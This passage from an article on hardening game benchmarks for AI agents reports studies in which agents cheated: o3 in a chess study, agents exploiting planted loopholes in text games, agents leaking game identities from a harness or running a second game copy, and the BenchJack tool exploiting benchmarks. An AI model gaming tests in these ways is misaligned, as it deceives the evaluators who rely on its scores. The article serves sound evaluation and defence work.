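The instructions told the models to win and didn't forbid any of this, so the study shows what happens when a rule is left unstated. When the researchers stopped calling the opponent "powerful", o3 cheated less often but didn't stop. When they removed an invitation to look around first, it used its own copy of the engine twice as often. Two related models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried to cheat.

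*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit bans by planting loopholes in 21 text games, including *Wordle*, *Minesweeper* and several bargaining games. The agent could browse simulated files, which might contain the answer or the game's program with a bug in it. In two-player games, a file might reveal the opponent's private instructions or let the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. The software automatically recorded when an agent used a loophole. This is an advantage over the chess study, whose automated judges disagreed in up to 25% of runs, so people had to check them.

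Across 12 models, agents used a loophole in 17.2% of trials, each a series of three games. Rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with five models, Roth and colleagues told some agents only to win, others to also follow the rules, and others not to exploit bugs or shortcuts. Each stricter instruction lowered the rate, but none brought it to zero.

The rate also rose as the games got harder, for example when *Wordle* allowed two guesses instead of six. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually want hard games because easy ones don't separate good agents from mediocre ones.

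Some of these agents may have opened a file out of curiosity, since the main set of instructions didn't say which files were off limits. But access clearly mattered, because two models read the *Wordle* answer every time when the instructions told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it. An evaluator should still write the rules down for agents willing to follow them, but the evaluation's design has to enforce them.

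### Keep the game out of the agent's reach

The most useful measure is to run the game on a separate machine. The agent receives images and sends back button presses, and it never handles the score. This prevents it from reading the ROM, the RAM or the source code, writing to the score counter, or loading a saved state. Most of the tricks in the chess study would have failed under this setup, because they depended on files stored on the same machine as the agent.

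A game can seem isolated when it isn't. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a harness for coding agents that play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An early version ran the agent in a sealed environment, kept the game's software behind a server and left the game's name out of the instructions. But the name still appeared in the list of running programs, and web search was on. One agent appears to have identified the game and downloaded a record of results or something similar. An older agent seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count.

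Rodionov discarded the results from the leaky versions. The new harness contains no trace of the game's name, blocks all internet access except to the service that runs the model, and prevents a second copy from starting. Agents with fewer instructions on how to work had used the leaks more often, so a harness that seems safe with one agent may not be safe with another.

Programs need the same treatment as live agents. In some tasks in *MELD* (2026), a system in which AI agents do research, the agents write a program that plays repeated games against an opponent. The scoring software runs outside the agents' workspace and hides the opponent's random numbers from the submitted program. It also creates a clean folder for each scoring run, so that nothing one program leaves behind can help the next.

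Isolation takes engineering time and rules out some legitimate methods, such as that of Weng's Ant program, which planned with its own copy of the simulator. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) offers a compromise for tests where the model is supposed to know the rules. The model gets the source code of an unpublished game without the data for about half of the levels, so it can practise with the real rules but not on the test levels. On the levels it still contained, this cut-down simulator matched the original on every frame of 525,000 steps. It returns an error if asked for a missing level.

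Isolating the game does not stop an agent from triggering a bug with the joystick, as the *Q\*bert* agent did. It also does not remove what a model learned in training, and Rodionov warns that a model might recognise a public game just by looking at it. The agent can still work out the random numbers from what it sees.

### Hide the seed and keep play from revealing it

A hidden seed should come from an unpredictable source. Operating systems provide one that, according to NetHackWiki, draws on events such as the timing of keystrokes. If every game gets a new seed from this source, replaying a stored list of inputs is no longer useful, and nobody can get a favorable seed by choosing when to start. The only significant drawback is that scores vary more from game to game.

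A hidden seed protects a game only if nobody can work it out from what the game shows. The predictor in the coin game never knew the starting state, but its expected score was still 97.5 correct guesses out of 100, because five flips were enough to identify the generator's state. The seed of the *NetHack* game that *SWAGGINZZZ* describes was also unpredictable, but there were only 4.3 billion possible seeds, and the right one could be identified from the character's belongings.

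Keeping the formula secret as well is a weak defence. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on number sequences from linear congruential generators, the type the coin uses. The networks then predicted sequences from generators with multipliers absent from the training data and up to 2^32 possible states. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, got similar results for generators that scramble their state before outputting any of it, even when the networks received only one bit of each number, equivalent to a coin flip. The number of outputs needed grew with the square root of the number of states, so predicting a generator with four times as many states took about twice as many outputs.

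The researchers trained these networks for this one task, and their largest scrambled generators had only about 4 million states. So a game-playing model probably won't learn to do this incidentally. But a coding agent could train such a network or, more simply, try the common generator formulas one by one.

Using several generators can even make random events easier to predict. The developers of the card game *Slay the Spire* gave different kinds of random event their own generators so that events in a fight wouldn't affect later rewards. According to tck.mn's *correlated randomness sts2*, they started all the generators in the same state, so every generator produced the same numbers and a player could use past events to predict future ones. The sequel adds a different number to the seed for each generator, which helps only if the generator turns related seeds into unrelated sequences.

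The evaluator can also reseed during play, as NetHack's public server once did. Suppose the coin game jumps to a new, secret random state every 10 flips, and the predictor knows when. In each block it guesses five flips at random, getting 2.5 right on average, then calculates the other five. Its expected score is 7.5 out of 10, or 75 out of 100. For blocks of *n* flips, where *n* is at least 5, its expected share of correct predictions is (*n* − 2.5)/*n*.

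| How often the coin game gets new randomness | Stored list | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 50 | 97.5 |
| Every 20 flips | 50 | 87.5 |
| Every 10 flips | 50 | 75 |
| Every 5 flips | 50 | 50 |
| Every flip | 50 | 50 |

Only fresh randomness at every flip holds every player to 50, so the last two rows aren't equally safe, even though they look it. A cleverer predictor also uses the first few flips of each block to improve its next guesses, which raises its score to 82.5 with blocks of ten and to 65 with blocks of five. Reseeding at intervals limits what a predictor can gain, but the evaluator can't say by how much without knowing how fast the best predictor recovers.

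In practice, fresh randomness means a cryptographic generator, which is designed so that nobody can calculate the next output from earlier ones in any realistic amount of time. A generator that takes very long to repeat itself can still be predictable. NetHackWiki mentions the Mersenne Twister as a modern alternative to *NetHack*'s old generator, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs from the standard version can calculate all the rest. The evaluator should also keep the generator off the agent's machine and draw each number only after the agent has committed to the action it affects.

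Making a game's random numbers unpredictable requires the evaluator to change the game. A console game's random number generator is part of the ROM, so the evaluator must patch it, check that every event keeps its original odds, and accept that human records on the unpatched game are no longer a perfect comparison. Even perfect randomness doesn't stop an agent from retrying until it gets lucky, so the evaluator must also allow only one attempt per game and count every attempt.

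### Record everything and release it later

An evaluator can keep a game's random numbers secret during the test and still make the results reproducible by publishing the numbers afterward, since other researchers need them to repeat the game.

A cryptographic generator produces its whole sequence of random numbers from a secret number called a key. Before the test, the evaluator chooses one key at random for each game and publishes a *hash* of the list, a short code that anyone can compute from the list but that doesn't reveal it. After the test, the evaluator releases the keys. Anyone can then rebuild each game exactly and check that the keys match the hash, which shows that the evaluator didn't swap in other games after seeing the scores. The released games can't be used for scoring again, because an agent could memorise them.

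This works only if the game is repeatable, and making it repeatable takes care. *What is seeding?*, from the developers of the dungeon game *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, describes a "major and ongoing overhaul" to make the same seed produce the same layout, items and monsters every time. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of 20 text games with made-up rules, has deterministic outcomes so that researchers can replay a game and see where the agent went wrong. ARC-AGI-3's developers test their games by replaying recordings of known wins and losses.

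The log should contain every input with its frame number, the key, and the exact version of the game. An hour of inputs at 60 frames a second takes up about 216 kilobytes, because one byte per frame is enough for any of the Atari joystick's 18 actions. If the agent also has tools, Shao and colleagues recommend keeping its commands, the files and web pages it touched, and hashes of what it submitted. Replaying the log exposes edited memory and spliced recordings, but not prediction of the game's random numbers.

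### Freeze the program before the test

If an agent writes a program, the evaluator should take a copy, remove its access to the model that wrote it, and only then choose the seeds. Otherwise the agent can keep adjusting the program to fit the test, or add a branch for each seed it has seen. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of rule-learning puzzles, applies the same principle to its private tasks. Submitters send their code to where the tasks are held, so the tasks never reach the submitter's machine, "which could keep whatever it was shown".

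Freezing the program is the wrong choice when the intended skill is learning from experience, because the program can no longer improve. Freezing also doesn't stop a program from inferring the random number generator's state during play, so the evaluator also needs random numbers that the program can't predict.

### Test on levels nobody has seen

New random seeds change a game's chance events but often leave the map unchanged, so the evaluator also needs new levels to find out whether an agent can play the game in general. An early large test on new levels was OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), in which teams trained agents to play *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game of running and jumping through obstacle courses.

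*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark of 58 levels from three *Sonic* games, 11 for testing and the rest for training. Agents saw only the picture, and the game carried out a quarter of their actions one frame late, a form of sticky actions. An agent could keep learning on each test level for a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of game time. Its score was the average over all its attempts, each worth at most 10,000 points.

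OpenAI built new levels for the contest. Over two months, 229 teams submitted agents, about 20 times each on average, and after every submission they saw a score and a video from one of five leaderboard levels. Because teams could easily have tuned their agents to those five levels, OpenAI tested the top ten in the final on 11 other levels, three times each with different seeds. The winner scored 4,692, against 4,070 for OpenAI's own best baseline. The ranking changed only a little, so the leading teams had probably not overfitted badly.

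A program can do rather well without looking at the screen, so OpenAI's conclusion that "one can't cheat through this problem" goes too far. Nichol and colleagues had already tested such a program, JERK, which tries simple movements and then repeats the sequences with the best average reward more and more often. JERK scored 1,904, while PPO, which does look at the screen, scored 1,489 when it trained only on the test levels. PPO scored 3,128 when it practiced on the training levels first, and people scored 7,438.

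JERK couldn't prepare a list of actions for a level it had never seen, so it made one during the test. Each attempt lasted at most 4,500 steps, so a million steps allowed at least 222 attempts per level. Delaying the actions didn't prevent this either, because JERK scored each sequence by its average result over many attempts and kept those that usually worked. Testing on unseen levels stops an agent from using a list made beforehand, but the evaluator also has to limit the number of attempts to stop it from making one during the test.

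Designing levels by hand also takes a lot of work, and a few dozen may be too few. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents struggled to generalise from the few *Sonic* training levels, which made progress hard to measure. The paper's 16 games use code to generate their levels, so an evaluator can create as many as they like.

### Keep whole games secret

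A model can use what it has read about a famous game even when the levels are new. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that a model shown screenshots from existing benchmarks recognised many of the games and could describe their rules from memory. *OmniGameArena* therefore uses 12 newly built games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, treats its 25 public games only as a demonstration. The real scores come from 110 private games. To show how little a public score means, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human play. The paper also reports tests of harnesses that researchers had built around a few public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

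A new game can still resemble an old one. *Continual-ARC* checked for this by running the solution to each proposed puzzle rule on all 1,920 public tasks from two older ARC benchmarks, and dropped six rules whose solutions solved at least one of those tasks.

Secrecy makes a score harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, but Epoch AI doesn't name the game or publish the instructions, examples or transcripts. This makes it hard to prepare for the benchmark, but readers have to trust that the puzzles are sound and that no model found a shortcut. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing games as they retire them. Secret games can also leak, because testing a model through its maker's servers sends the game to those servers. For that reason, ARC Prize uses 55 of its private games for such tests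 and guards the other 55 more closely.

### Attack the test before the agents do

All of these measures can contain mistakes, and the evaluator who designed them is badly placed to notice. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to attack a benchmark. It maps how the benchmark works, looks for eight known types of flaw, and tries to build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model in a real test.

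BenchJack, run on ten popular benchmarks for programming, web browsing and computer use, found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. These figures measure what an agent could exploit, so they don't show that published scores on these benchmarks are false. They do show that widely used benchmarks had no working defence against an agent that tried to exploit them.

Patching worked well only on benchmarks whose original design was sound. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and the patch nearly always stopped the exploit it targeted. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked again, and the patch had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four kept the agent well separated from the scoring. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no further exploits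 in two of them. When the agent and the scorer share a program, patches can't separate them, so the evaluator has to redesign the test.

Wang and colleagues also turned the eight types of flaw into a checklist of 30 points. Several apply directly to games: run the scoring code outside the agent's machine, verify that nobody has altered it, give the agent internet access only where the task needs it, and don't quietly leave crashed runs out of the average. Another point is to run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. In games this check would have flagged Atari *Tennis* and Ant, which both reward inaction. ARC Prize uses a similar check with random play, which should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. (The opening level of one public game falls well short of that, at one in 355.)

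None of the eight types covers predictable random numbers, so a game evaluator has to add them. The simplest way to test for such exploits is to write two cheating programs, one that replays a winning list of moves and one that tries to predict the random number generator. Both should do badly before any real agent takes the test.

The evaluator can also limit how much an undiscovered exploit raises an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a human takes. If a person needs 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a trick that takes 2, the agent is ten times as efficient, but it gets credit for being at most 1.15 times as efficient. The drawback is that a brilliant solution found without an exploit gets no more credit than one slightly better than a human's.

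### A specification for one game

The falling-block game from the beginning shows how these choices fit together. The evaluator claims that a score measures how well an agent places pieces from the screen without knowing which piece comes next. The specification might contain the following.

The agent receives the picture and may press left, right, rotate and drop. It has no access to the ROM, RAM, source code, saved states or internet, and the game runs on another machine. The game runs at 60 frames a second and doesn't wait for the agent. Because the claim doesn't compare agents with people, there is no artificial reaction delay. A model that is too slow may play a paused version, with its results reported separately.

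All seven piece shapes are equally likely. A cryptographic generator on the game's machine draws each piece only after the previous one has landed, using a new key for every game. The evaluator publishes the hash of the keys before testing and releases the keys when testing ends. The test doesn't use sticky actions because the unpredictable pieces already make a stored list of moves useless, and delays would only add noise.

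The number of games needed depends on how much scores vary. Suppose trial games have a standard deviation of 30,000 points. Over 100 games, the average has a standard error of 30,000/√100 = 3,000 points, which is enough to separate agents that differ by 10,000 or more. Halving the error would take 400 games. Types of games that involve more luck require many more plays. *Game Arena* (2026), Google's competition between language models, uses 40 games for each pair of models in chess but 20,000 hands in poker. In the falling-block game, every agent plays each of 100 games once, and all 100 scores count.

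For the audit, the evaluator replays every game in a clean copy, has reviewers read the transcripts, and counts the pieces. If the 100 games contain 100,000 pieces, about 14,286 should be long bars, and in 95% of cases the count will be within about 220 of that. A bigger difference suggests that the generator is faulty or has been tampered with. In a few extra games, the evaluator blacks out the screen, moves pieces and reseeds the generator during play.

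Results appear in three tables, which the evaluator never combines:

| | Live play | Programs | Unrestricted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | The model itself | A frozen program that the model wrote | A list of inputs that the model submits |
| What the model may use | The screen | 1,000 practice games with other keys | ROM, RAM, saved states and a known seed |
| Random pieces | Hidden and unpredictable | Hidden and unpredictable | From the original game's generator |
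| Score | Average of 100 games | Average of 100 new games | Best replay in a clean copy |
| What it is evidence of | Seeing, deciding and keeping up | Writing a program that plays well | Search and reverse engineering |

"Unrestricted" applies to the game, not to the evaluator's computers. An agent in that category may disassemble the ROM, but it can't access the machine that replays its list of inputs and computes the score.

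The specification also has to define what happens when a run breaks a rule. If an agent tries to read RAM and fails, its score stands, and the evaluator reports the attempt. If it succeeds in even one of its 100 games, the evaluator removes all 100 from the live table and publishes what happened. If only the affected game were dropped, an agent would risk little by cheating. The evaluator then closes the loophole, retests the agent once with 100 new keys, and checks the logs of earlier agents for the same exploit. Allowing several retests would let the agent's maker keep the luckiest result. If the score falls from 100,000 to 60,000, the evaluator reports the 40,000-point difference, which Shao and colleagues call the *Mislead gap*, as an estimate of how much the exploit added to the score.

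An agent may also find an exploit that no rule mentions. The evaluator shouldn't accuse the agent of cheating, but should keep its score out of the live table. The evaluator then describes the exploit, adds a rule against it, fixes the game and retests every agent that might be affected. The agent can still enter the exploit as an unrestricted solution if it works in that category.

Crashes need a rule too, because repeating only the games that crashed can distort the average. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reruns all 25 games if one of them fails beyond repair, which happened once, when a computer restarted. Agents that struggle in those games take longer and so are more likely to be interrupted by a crash, which means that replacing only the crashed runs would tend to remove low scores. In the falling-block game, good players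 last longer, so it would tend to remove high scores. Rerunning all 100 games with new keys avoids both problems, provided the evaluator decides whether a crash was technical before looking at the scores.
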